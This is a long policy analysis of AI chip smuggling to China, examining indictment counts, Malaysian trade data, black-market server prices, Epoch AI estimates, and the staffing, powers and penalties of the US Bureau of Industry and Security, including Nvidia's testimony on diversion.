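Prosecutors brought the first charges in 2025 in four of the seven smuggling cases compared earlier, and in 2026 in the other three. Six of the seven schemes had allegedly begun before 2025, although news of the charges could reasonably suggest that smuggling took off that year. The number of charges depends on how much smuggling there is, how much of it investigators find, how many cases prosecutors take up and how long they take to bring charges.

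### How can charges rise while smuggling falls?

In simplified form, the relationship is:

Charges in a year = schemes active when the conduct took place × detection rate × share prosecuted

Suppose smugglers run 100 schemes in 2024. Investigators detect 10% of them, and prosecutors bring charges in half of the detected cases two years later, which produces five sets of charges in 2026. If there are ten sets in 2027, any of the changes below could explain the increase.

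| What changed in 2025 | Schemes | Detection rate | Share prosecuted | Charges in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| More smuggling | 200 | 10% | 50% | 10 |
| More investigators | 100 | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| Keener prosecutors | 100 | 10% | 100% | 10 |
| Less smuggling, much better detection | 50 | 40% | 50% | 10 |

In the last row, charges double although smuggling has halved. Even if smuggling did double in 2025, it might have collapsed by the time the charges appeared. Charges could also double for a single year, even if smuggling held steady, if prosecutors started taking one year instead of two to bring a case, because they would charge two years' worth of schemes in that year.

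Policy affects these numbers too. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift in May 2025 from licensing sales in advance to a "more reactive enforcement posture". Under licensing, officials can refuse a suspicious order before it becomes a smuggling case. If they rely on enforcement instead, the same order may end in an indictment, so the number of cases can rise without any change in what buyers attempt.

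The law changed in November 2026. A large rental to a Chinese company that was legal in October may now involve a violation if the supplier knowingly provides the chips without a licence. A count of violations that includes such deals will therefore probably rise in 2027, even if Chinese companies rent less.

### Do the cases look different by date of conduct?

Sorting the seven cases by the year in which the conduct allegedly took place removes part of the delay problem. A scheme that lasted three years counts once in each of those years.

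| Year | Cases first charged | Schemes allegedly active |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0 | 1 |
| 2023 | 0 | 4 |
| 2024 | 0 | 6 |
| 2025 | 4 | 5 |
| 2026 | 3 | 1 |

The sudden jump in 2025 disappears. The drop to one active scheme in 2026 is very weak evidence of a decline, because about half of these cases took more than two years from first conduct to first charge. Most schemes that began in 2025 or 2026 would not yet be public. The counts in the last two rows will probably rise for years, while the 2023 count is closer to complete.

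Epidemiologists have the same problem when laboratories report infections late, and they correct for it by estimating what share of recent cases laboratories have reported so far. This works with thousands of infections, but with seven smuggling cases, one new indictment could change the trend.

Even what counts as a case is unclear. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against three people in the Supermicro scheme, and in December it announced an indictment of three people in the same scheme. Only Shuwei Shao was new, so adding up the press releases gives six defendants instead of four. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Shao as working on Megaspeed's behalf. Epoch AI had treated Megaspeed and the Supermicro buyer as separate cases with different suppliers. If any of the same servers passed through both, Epoch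 AI's list counts them twice.

A simple count of cases also gives the 400 A100s in the Florida case the same weight as the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case. Weighting by value would fix that but make the trend depend almost entirely on when the Supermicro scheme took place.

### Seizures and penalties

OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) reports that customs officers stopped 72 servers worth $13 million that had been declared as computer components. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* describes a seizure of 30 servers. If these were separate seizures, the value per server more than doubled, from about $180,000 to $400,000. Otherwise, the two accounts disagree about the number of servers.

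Dollar values are a poor measure of quantity. Thirty servers of the latest type might be worth $15 million at American prices, but about $90 million at the prices Chinese buyers reportedly faced in late 2026. The total value of seizures could therefore rise sixfold even if officers seized the same number of servers.

Seizures also increase when a country starts looking for smuggled chips. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Washington was asking Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and Malaysia was planning tighter rules. A Malaysian seizure in 2026 could result from that pressure.

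Penalties are even less useful for measuring a trend. The $140 million resolution of July 2025 concerned chip-design software, so it is not evidence about chip smuggling. Grunewald and Fist calculated that several of the smuggling cases documented in 2024 could each have led to a penalty of more than $200 million. With penalties that large, the annual total would depend mostly on whether one big case settled that year.

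### What do Malaysia's imports show?

Trade data appear within weeks and don't depend on what investigators find. Malaysia imported a then-record $2.74 billion worth of GPUs from Taiwan in April 2025, bringing the total for the first four months of the year to $6.45 billion, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* attributes the numbers to Taiwan's trade administration and puts the January figure at $1.12 billion, up 700% from a year earlier.

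Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, the last an increase of 366% in a year. Growth rates this high partly reflect how little Malaysia bought before. Some commentators have since cited a 366% rise as a possible effect of the disputed gap for Chinese-owned subsidiaries. If they mean this one, the gap can't explain it, because BIS did not create the uncertainty about those subsidiaries until May.

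APH Networks' *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* gives two other possible reasons: Malaysia was building data centres, and buyers were hurrying to get chips before the AI Diffusion Rule applied in mid-May. Both seem likely to have contributed. At the average price of Megaspeed's imports, $6.45 billion would buy about 190,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling in 2025 is 280,000 chips, or about 93,000 in four months. Even if all of those had gone through Malaysia, about half of the imports would have had another purpose.

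Imports of these goods were growing elsewhere too, so it would help to know whether Malaysia's share of world trade in them was rising. The Federal Reserve (2026) publishes a monthly series of world AI-related imports that could serve as the baseline. But a rising share would not show whether the chips arriving in Malaysia were then shipped to other countries.

A better approach is to compare the importing and exporting countries' records of the same trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that in 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could produce this mismatch. The exporter has a strong reason to deceive Malaysian officials, but the importer has little reason to deceive Chinese customs because trading in the chips is legal in China.

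At $34,000 a chip, the missing $3.2 billion would be about 94,000 chips, or a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for the two years. But such gaps can also have innocent causes. A country may record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they go next. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold to China through Singapore could then appear as an import from Malaysia in China's data and as an export to Singapore in Malaysia's. Many servers also contain no controlled chips.

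This mismatch is probably the best public indicator for following changes over time. Its ordinary causes should be fairly stable from month to month, so a sudden increase would be suspicious. The mismatch would become less useful if smugglers learned that researchers were comparing the two sets of forms and began lying on both.

### Nvidia's sales to Singapore

Nvidia reported $10.2 billion of revenue from Singapore for the quarter ending in July 2025, which was 22% of its total and 81% more than a year earlier. The next quarter's report no longer listed Singapore separately. Rogelberg (2026) explains in *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year* that Nvidia had begun classifying revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters instead of the billing address.

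The change came soon after Nvidia's ban on sales to Megaspeed, which the company dates to June. Shiva Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia, told Rogelberg that correlation is not causation and that public information cannot establish why Nvidia made the change. Nvidia's October 2025 report stated the new method. News Made Clear's *Did Singapore disappear from Nvidia’s revenue table without explanation?* (2026) covers a later dispute over whether the company had also explained its reason.

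The old figure was a poor measure of diversion anyway. Nvidia reported that customers used Singapore "to centralize invoicing" and that the products almost always went elsewhere. If a cloud company received the bill in Singapore for servers in Texas, the figure would rise even though no chips went to Southeast Asia.

Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, gives a much larger figure of $104 billion for the external revenue of Nvidia's Singapore business in 2025, up 72%. Four quarters at the July rate would total only $41 billion, so the two figures presumably measure different things. The larger one may cover everything Nvidia's Singapore company sold, wherever the customers were.

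Classifying sales by headquarters could be more informative, because sales to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary should count as sales to China. But Nvidia sells mainly to server makers and distributors, and the buyers that concern investigators are further down the supply chain, so neither method would identify a front company that bought from Supermicro. The change also makes it impossible to compare Nvidia's Singapore revenue before and after the summer of 2025.

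### Why have black-market prices risen so much?

Prices can respond to a crackdown within days. The mid-2025 price in the table below is from the Financial Times investigation. The 2026 prices are from *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (凤凰网, 2026); *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026); *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026); and *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), which relays reporting from the South China Morning Post.

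| Date | Server | Price in China | Multiple of US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | B200 | $420,000–490,000 | About 1.5 |
| April 2026 | B300 | Nearly $1 million | – |
| June 2026 | B300 | $1.1 million | About 2.75 |
| 9 November 2026 | B300 | $2.8 million | – |
| 26 November 2026 | B300 | Up to $3.4 million | 5–6 |
| Early December 2026 | B300 | $3 million, reportedly out of stock | – |

A higher price could mean that fewer chips are getting in, or that more people want them, in which case smugglers may be selling more than before. To tell which, we also need to know whether the number of chips sold rose or fell.

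The evidence on quantity is mixed. 方 reports that resellers in Shenzhen said they had run out of B300 servers and that buyers had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s. The price of five-year-old A100 servers had already tripled in June, to as much as $82,000. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) links that rise to the crackdown and to a customs freeze. Buyers would hardly pay three times as much for such old machines if newer ones were easy to find.

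On the other hand, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that the reseller GPU Mart attributed a surge in its B300 sales to the new American rule. Sellers have an interest in making their goods seem popular, but the claim is plausible because a company that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia has more reason to buy smuggled ones.

Rental prices also suggest a shortage inside China. The cost of renting a B300 there rose by nearly 10% between mid-November and early December, while in the United States it had fallen by 7% since October, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. Grunewald and Fist cite a September 2024 Financial Times article that found Nvidia's AI chips were then cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

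These prices suggest that it had become much harder to get the newest chips into China by late 2026, which weakens the claim that unrevised controls steadily lose their effect. If evasion were getting easier, competition between smugglers should have pushed the markup down, but it rose from about 50% to at least 400% in less than a year and a half. The November rule can't explain most of the rise, because the price had already reached $2.8 million by 9 November, before the rule was issued. More likely causes are arrests, the May guidance on Chinese-owned subsidiaries and closer checks by suppliers, none of which required a new regulation.

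The comparison is rough, since it uses two different chips and sellers' asking prices. Chinese demand may also have grown for reasons unrelated to American enforcement. Nvidia was imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners by early November, and Beijing was holding up legal H200 imports. Both measures would push Chinese buyers towards the black market. If many of them bought there, prices and smuggling could have risen together.

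### Chinese procurement records

Unlike prices, public contracts can show that a particular institution bought a particular chip. But the C4ADS (2026) study covers only about six months of government records, so researchers would need to repeat the search for other years to identify a trend.

Even then, the count could be misleading. Once a university learns that American researchers read its tenders, it can ask for "a server" without giving a model number, and the count would fall even if purchases stayed the same. The count could also rise because of resales of A100s that had entered China legally.

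Public institutions are also probably a small part of the market, and private companies such as ByteDance don't have to publish tenders when they buy servers. Tender records are therefore better for showing whether military laboratories are getting restricted chips than for measuring the overall growth of smuggling.

### Did smuggling increase from 2024 to 2025?

Epoch AI's yearly estimates combine several of these kinds of evidence. Its median estimate rose by a factor of about 1.7, from 169,000 chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. Measured in computing power, it roughly tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100 equivalents.

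Most of the difference comes from better chips. The average smuggled chip was worth 0.94 H100e in 2024 and 1.71 in 2025, as Blackwells replaced older models. This matters for what Chinese developers can do, but it doesn't mean that smugglers became better at getting past officials, because the same number of boxes held faster chips.

The 90% intervals for the two years are wide and overlap substantially. If the errors in the two years were unrelated, the intervals would imply roughly a 73% chance that the number of chips rose and a 91% chance that their computing power did. If Epoch AI erred in the same direction in both years, an increase would be more certain, because a shared error partly cancels out in the comparison.

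But these percentages depend on the model measuring both years equally well. Epoch AI gives one range for the detection rate rather than a range for each year. In the half of its model based on known cases, a rise in detection could look like a rise in smuggling. If journalists and investigators found 20% of diversion in 2024 and 33% in 2025, known cases would be about 1.7 times as high in 2025 even if smuggling stayed flat.

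The other half, based on sellers inside China, has a different weakness. The midpoint of the range for the number of sellers fell from about 75 to 63, and much of the growth comes from assuming that each seller could handle larger volumes while the United States was restricting the H20. Epoch AI based that assumption on the Financial Times investigation, in which one company, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400 million of sales.

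Epoch AI also publishes quarterly figures, but they are poorly suited to checking what happened after each new rule. It divided the 2024 total between quarters according to Nvidia's H100 production three months earlier, and the 2025 total using its assumptions about the periods before, during and after the H20 restriction. A rise during the restriction would therefore partly reflect those assumptions, so using the figures to test whether the restriction increased smuggling would be circular.

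Smuggling probably increased in 2025, since several independent reports describe large shipments of new chips. The size of the increase is much less certain. Epoch AI doesn't predict that the increase will continue, and it notes that the disruption of several large operations may have reduced smuggling since then.

### Would growth prove that the controls had atrophied?

Stricter controls can increase smuggling. When a company can buy an H20 legally, it has less reason to pay a smuggler. When BIS required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, the legal supply disappeared and smuggled chips became more valuable. The $1 billion of sales that the Financial Times found took place over the next three months.

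Epoch AI writes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted its restriction on the H20 in July. China then limited H20 imports, and it is unclear whether smuggling recovered. Smuggling apparently grew after officials tightened the rules and shrank after they loosened them, which is the opposite of what atrophy would produce.

However, smugglers might have been unusually busy that spring even if BIS had not restricted the H20. Blackwell servers were becoming widely available, and buyers expected the AI Diffusion Rule to apply from 15 May.

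The H20 restriction probably reduced China's total supply somewhat even if smuggling increased, so an increase would not show that the restriction failed. Between the H20's introduction in 2024 and the restriction, China imported H20s totaling about 220,000 H100e, or 44,000 H100e a quarter over roughly five quarters. Epoch AI's estimate for the smuggling that the Financial Times reported is also 44,000 H100e. The smuggled chips may therefore have replaced about as much arithmetic performance as China lost, though not the H20s' advantage in running finished models. But some of them would have been smuggled anyway, so not all of them offset the lost imports.

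Smuggling's share of China's supply can mislead in a similar way, because it rises when legal supply falls, even if smuggling doesn't grow. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. They expected the share to be much larger in 2025 because the H20 restriction and the TSMC investigation would cut off other sources.

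Indicators of evasion can also improve because the controls have been loosened. If BIS abolished the licence requirement, chip smuggling would end and every indicator would improve, but China could buy as many chips as it liked. The total computing power available to Chinese companies and the price they paid for it are better measures of whether the controls work. To judge whether atrophy is the cause of a problem, investigators would also need to know which chips moved through gaps that a revision could have closed.

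### What data would settle the question?

The most direct evidence would come from inspecting a random sample of servers. Officials would draw the sample from a list of every controlled server sold in a region, then check that each one was where it should be and could switch on. If 5% were missing one year and 10% the next, diversion would have grown as a share of sales. Officials would need to inspect about 430 servers a year to detect a change that large reliably, or more if the servers were concentrated in a few data centres.

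BIS makes end-use checks, but it does not seem to check a random sample of buyers. Inspectors want to catch smugglers, so they have good reason to visit suspicious buyers first, but the share of failed checks then depends on how well they choose whom to visit. Choosing even a small part of the checks at random would give a much better measure of the trend in evasion.

A full comparison of chips sold with chips located would be better still. Server makers already have part of the data, since their records show where each server first went, but someone still has to find out where it is now. Gigabyte matched the serial numbers of servers reportedly found in Shanghai to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). But it did so about a year after the shipments,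 when others had already found the servers.

Governments in the region don't have that information either. On 19 November 2026, Malaysia's deputy minister promised to work with customs to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026)). Less than two weeks later, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Malaysia lacked proper records of chip customers and asked Washington for the importers' names (CNA, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026)). This was 20 months after Washington had asked Malaysia to track every shipment.

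Grunewald and Fist proposed that BIS require a notification whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled chip, which would create a running record of who should have each one. No such general requirement exists, though the November 2026 rule creates a partial record by requiring exporters to report sales under the exemption for US-headquartered companies. Software that checks a chip's location could provide data to compare with such records. Grunewald and Fist also want intelligence agencies to estimate the scale of smuggling. If the agencies have done so, the result isn't public.

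Licensing data could also soon be useful. Until November 2026, most sales to Malaysian companies needed no licence, so licence totals would have missed them. Now BIS should learn about nearly every lawful shipment to Malaysia, either from a licence application or from an exporter's report. If it published the quantities by country, researchers could subtract them from Taiwan's recorded exports to see how many servers were arriving without permission. BIS has not published such figures for AI chips. The public knows about individual approvals, including those for H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, mainly from press reports.

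## Does the weakness lie in the rules or in their enforcement?

The chips in the American smuggling cases all required a licence for export to China, so the shipments were already illegal without a newer rule. This is the starting point for the main rival to the atrophy argument, which is that the rules were good enough but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lacked either the means or the will to enforce them.

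*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine*, a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, makes the fullest case that the weakness lies in enforcement. Published in December 2024 after a 15-month inquiry, it calls American export controls "strong on paper, weak in practice". Most of its evidence concerns ordinary chips in Russian weapons, but BIS enforces the controls on AI chips too.

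### How many people enforce the controls?

In 2024 BIS had a budget of $191 million. Its funding for export controls had hardly grown since 2010 after inflation, while the number of license applications it handled each year had doubled since 2012, to more than 40,000.

In a separate review, GAO found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, and that its funded posts rose from 403 to 585. This growth can be reconciled with the earlier finding, because GAO's figures appear not to adjust for inflation, and BIS spent much of the recent money on the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and on a new office that protects American communications supply chains. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, which makes it hard to say how many people it needs.

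BIS had 11 export control officers abroad in 2024. They worked in Germany, Finland, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, India, China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore, and each also covered the surrounding area. Singapore was the only post in Southeast Asia, so Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had no resident officer. Countries that no officer covered got a visit only once every two or three years, from a pair of agents who typically made 25 to 30 checks in a week.

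The staff has grown since then, and BIS wants it to grow much faster. The table draws on the subcommittee's figures, Torres (2026) in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, and testimony by BIS head Kessler (2026) in *FY27 BIS Budget*.

| | 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of the whole bureau | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Budget of the enforcement unit | – | $122 million | $301 million |
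| Posts in the enforcement unit | – | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement staff abroad | 11 officers and an analyst | 25 | 65 |

The $44 million increase for 2026 let BIS start hiring, mainly agents and overseas officers, according to Miller & Chevalier. The 2027 request would add another $215 million, of which $179 million would go to the enforcement unit. Congress may not approve the full amount. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the administration requested at least $158 million for enforcement for 2026, but the unit received $122 million.

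Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. I think the complaint is fair, though an agency head asking for money has an obvious reason to make it. The bureau has 25 people abroad, which is a small number when its rules apply almost everywhere.

### What can an end-use check find?

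In an end-use check, officials visit a buyer to confirm that it is a genuine business, received the goods, and still has them or can explain where they went. They then grade the result as favourable, unfavourable (they found a violation or false information) or unverified (they could not tell, perhaps because they could not find the company). BIS told the subcommittee that about a quarter of checks were graded unfavourable or unverified.

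The Bureau of Industry and Security made 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. If a quarter again went badly, that would be about 460. But the checks cover every kind of dual-use product, so the figure is weak evidence about AI chips.

Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before the goods left. In the rest, inspectors could discover that a server had disappeared but not stop the shipment. The rules partly explain this timing, because BIS rarely hears in advance about a sale that needs no licence.

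More checks would not be enough unless they were also better. Replicas like those in the Supermicro case can fool an inspector who only reads labels, and even a perfect count of the chips would not reveal whether they were being rented out.

The bureau's computers made the work harder. Its main systems dated from 2006, and some searches in the licensing database required an exact match, so a search for "Inc." could miss a company filed under "Incorporated". This is a serious weakness against front companies, which can change their names at will. Staff could not search the text of documents in the investigations database. BIS estimated that modernising these systems would cost about $100 million, more than twice its budget increase for 2026. The bureau also lacked language skills. A former official told a House committee that it had employed one person proficient in Mandarin during the official's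 time there.

### Did BIS use the powers it had?

A shortage of money does not explain everything the subcommittee found. BIS can issue subpoenas, inspect company records and make arrests, and it is exempt from most of the procedures that slow other agencies. Its officials agreed that they could order chip companies to include specific checks in their compliance programmes, but they preferred voluntary cooperation. Between fiscal 2022 and May 2024, they reviewed the programmes of only four semiconductor-related companies. BIS even worried that the subcommittee's requests for records would make companies less willing to cooperate.

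Officials had also been promising bigger fines since January 2024, and by December they had announced none.

BIS has since become much more willing to punish companies. It also claims to have stopped "rubber-stamping" licences. By its count, the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List (about 44 a month), mostly for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, while BIS granted only 16 in the last nine months of 2025 (fewer than two a month). The comparison leaves out Chinese companies that are not on the list, such as Alibaba and Tencent, which the Trump administration reportedly allowed to buy H200s. The Biden-era licences do show that some controlled technology reached listed companies because officials approved it, rather than because the rules were badly written or poorly enforced.

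Megaspeed is the hardest case to reconcile with BIS's account of itself. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 but did not list the company until November 2026. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not acting sooner. Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. More agents would probably not have shortened the delay, because BIS already suspected the company and needed only to publish a notice or send a letter.

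### Who has to know the customer?

Under the law, sellers are liable even for honest mistakes about products, destinations and listed buyers, but they are liable for a buyer's plans only if they had reason to know of them. The government therefore has to say which destinations and companies are off limits, and the seller has to notice when something is wrong with a seemingly acceptable buyer.

This leaves companies to do most of the investigating, although the government often has better information. A server maker can look up a buyer's registration and visit its office, but it can't read intelligence reports or obtain a stranger's bank records. BIS can tell the seller what it knows. After a bad end-use check, its agents visit the exporter and, in the bureau's phrase, "knowledge them up". If the company then ships to the same buyer again, it can't easily claim ignorance. BIS can also notify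 a company formally through an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement.

Nvidia says it never got an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed and stopped the sales voluntarily in June 2025. If so, the government left the decision to a company that was earning money from Megaspeed. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to know why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has asked Commerce for a list of every such letter since January 2025.

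But Nvidia had some warning. Commerce investigators asked for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, a month before the ban. A careful seller would treat such a request as a reason to look harder at the customer, even though it does not prove smuggling.

The legal standard allows this kind of argument, since knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability". BIS told the subcommittee in 2024 that it had never brought a case on that basis. Companies could therefore assume they were safe unless investigators could prove actual knowledge. That assumption became much riskier with the Cadence case of July 2025, in which BIS alleged that the company had "reason to know" who its customer was.

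### What did Nvidia say about diversion?

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes and said buyers monitored themselves carefully. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) presents the two statements together.

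The first statement was hard to defend even when Huang made it. Reporters had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks the previous summer, and Singapore had charged three men over servers in February. Prosecutors now allege that the Supermicro conspirators were diverting servers in the weeks around Huang's remark. Huang could not have known about that allegation, and may have meant only that Nvidia's own checks had found nothing. The weight of a rack was a poor argument because smugglers can move racks by lorry, and most of the chips in the court cases were in much smaller servers.

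Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying about diversion. Huang replied, "It was not a lie," and said Nvidia had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In her opening statement, Warren also asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

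Huang's main defence, in his written testimony *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is that he believes Nvidia never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or planning to. This covers only part of the legal test, because a company that never believed its customer was smuggling can still have had reason to know, especially if it deliberately avoided finding out. Lawmakers have accused Huang of such "willful blindness" (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026), but nobody has proved it.

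Two days before the Senate hearing, House members questioned Huang in private for 11 hours. The committee's Republican majority reported that he did not know or could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed, how many chips it had sold to the company or why it had stopped. At the Senate hearing, however, Huang said Nvidia had stopped because Megaspeed seemed unwilling to show the boxes. The chief executive of a company that size might well not know the details of one account, but Huang had publicly vouched for this one in October, when he said Nvidia had counted every chip.

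Nvidia's method of counting can also miss servers bought through affiliates the company doesn't know about. Huang told senators that Nvidia compares the inventory in a data centre with what it shipped. He also said that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from media reports, according to the edited transcript *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). Nvidia could therefore have found every server it expected and still have missed those that a Japanese front company allegedly bought for Megaspeed.

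Caro blames Nvidia's business model, which never required it to know where its chips ended up. In fiscal 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18%, of Nvidia's revenue, while products shipped there accounted for less than 2%. But these figures suggest Nvidia had good information about where its products went first. It knew much less about where they went next, which depends mostly on server makers and their customers.

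Nvidia replies that "no company alone can stop smuggling". It has appointed a chief compliance officer and a head of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee on export controls. It has also developed software, Fleet Intelligence, to help locate its chips. These measures would have been more useful before 2025, and introducing them amounts to an admission that the earlier arrangements were not good enough. Still, Nvidia is right that it cannot stop smuggling alone. It usually sells to the server maker, which is closer to the final buyer and better placed to ask what thousands of servers are for.

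Supermicro's compliance staff asked questions, but their superiors allegedly overruled them. The subcommittee had proposed that outsiders regularly review every chip company's compliance programme, much as American law requires for money-transfer businesses. Such reviews might have helped, but only if managers could not choose a "friendly" auditor, as prosecutors say one manager did.

### Do the penalties deter?

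Civil and criminal penalties in BIS cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. BIS presents this as the return of deterrence. The total depends heavily on one company, Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software and paid $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties that BIS imposed in 2025. Without Cadence, administrative penalties would have been about $13 million, compared with $10 million the year before.

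Indictments rose more steadily, from 112 to 162. But these figures cover far more than chips. The convictions that BIS lists for fiscal 2025 include cases that involved sending drones to Mexican drug traffickers, smuggling guns and exporting stolen cars.

Cadence sold to a customer that was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List. Cadence's legal team noticed the signs and worked to end the relationship, but exports to an associated company continued. Cadence admitted 61 violations and pleaded guilty to a criminal charge.

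The larger penalty came in February 2026, when Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million. After BIS put one of Applied's customers on the Entity List, the company moved some assembly and testing to South Korea and continued to supply the customer from there. Its compliance staff concluded that the machines were no longer American, using a test from customs law that does not appear in the export rules.

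The $252 million penalty was the civil maximum, which is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The sales were therefore worth about $126 million. Criminal violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

Whether a fine of twice the sale deters anyone depends on how profitable the sale is and how likely the seller is to get caught. If a seller keeps a share *m* of the price as profit and has a probability *p* of paying the maximum fine, the expected fine exceeds the profit when:

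2*p* > *m*, or *p* > *m* ÷ 2

| Seller | Profit as a share of the price | Chance of a maximum fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker with a 10% margin (hypothetical) | 10% | 5% |
| Smuggler charging 1.5 times the US price (mid-2025) | 33% | 17% |
| Smuggler charging 5 times the US price (late 2026) | 80% | 40% |

The figures for smugglers' profits are upper limits because they exclude bribes, transport and lost shipments. Even so, the comparison suggests that fines can work well against a large manufacturer, which earns a modest margin, has money to lose and cares about its reputation. The subcommittee hoped for the same effect as in 2008, when the German company Siemens paid American authorities $800 million in a bribery case and other companies rushed to improve their controls.

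Front companies are much harder to deter. Epoch AI's central guess is that authorities or journalists detect 25% of diversion, and the share that ends in a maximum fine must be far lower. Doubling the legal maximum would halve the percentages in the last column, but a company like Hao Global, with almost no assets, could not pay the larger fine either. Prison is a more serious threat to the company's owner, but a weaker one to people who stay out of reach. Steven Chang, for example, remains a fugitive after prosecutors charged him in the Supermicro case in March 2026.

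The timing of that case is also discouraging, because the alleged relabelling of replicas took place five months after BIS announced the Cadence penalty. But one case can't show that penalties fail to deter smuggling, because nobody hears about the companies that decided against it.

Lutnick has argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). They might, judging by recent figures, but fines are a bad measure of success because a bureau that deterred every violation would collect none.

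### What does heavier enforcement cost lawful exporters?

Companies complained to GAO about unclear rules in 2024, well before the current crackdown. At the time, BIS was refining definitions, holding seminars and doing more outreach than usual. It has since done less outreach and imposed much larger penalties. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* points out that the 2027 budget request is almost entirely for enforcement, with little for licensing support. The request includes 290 more agents and 38 specialised engineers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The engineers would help decide licence questions but also serve as witnesses in criminal cases.

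The penalty against Bosch in June 2026 shows why companies worry. Two of the German manufacturer's subsidiaries had supplied Huawei with sensors and software made in Germany. BIS said these needed American licences under the foreign direct product rule, and that Bosch's small American compliance team had lacked the expertise to handle the rule when it appeared in 2020. Bosch reported the problem itself and still paid about $36 million. It knew the goods were for Huawei, so it was not blameless. But a smaller company could make the same mistake, and training would be a cheaper way for it to learn the rule than a fine.

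Evidence on licensing delays is mixed. Miller & Chevalier say that BIS processed applications more slowly, while BIS reports an average of 62 days in 2025, only two days longer than in 2024. That average covers only processed applications, so it may leave out difficult ones still pending. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, down from about 40,000 in 2023. Fewer companies may have applied, or BIS may have left more cases undecided.

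BIS staff still help exporters, and answered 35,516 telephone and email enquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15% more than the year before. The increase could reflect better service or more confusion. BIS took a year to clarify whether Chinese-owned subsidiaries needed licences, which suggests that some of the people asking were confused.

This affects smuggling as well as exporters' convenience. BIS relies on sellers to notice suspicious customers, and a compliance officer who spends the week working out what a rule means has less time to visit a warehouse in Johor. Sellers may also be less willing to report doubts if they expect to be fined for it.

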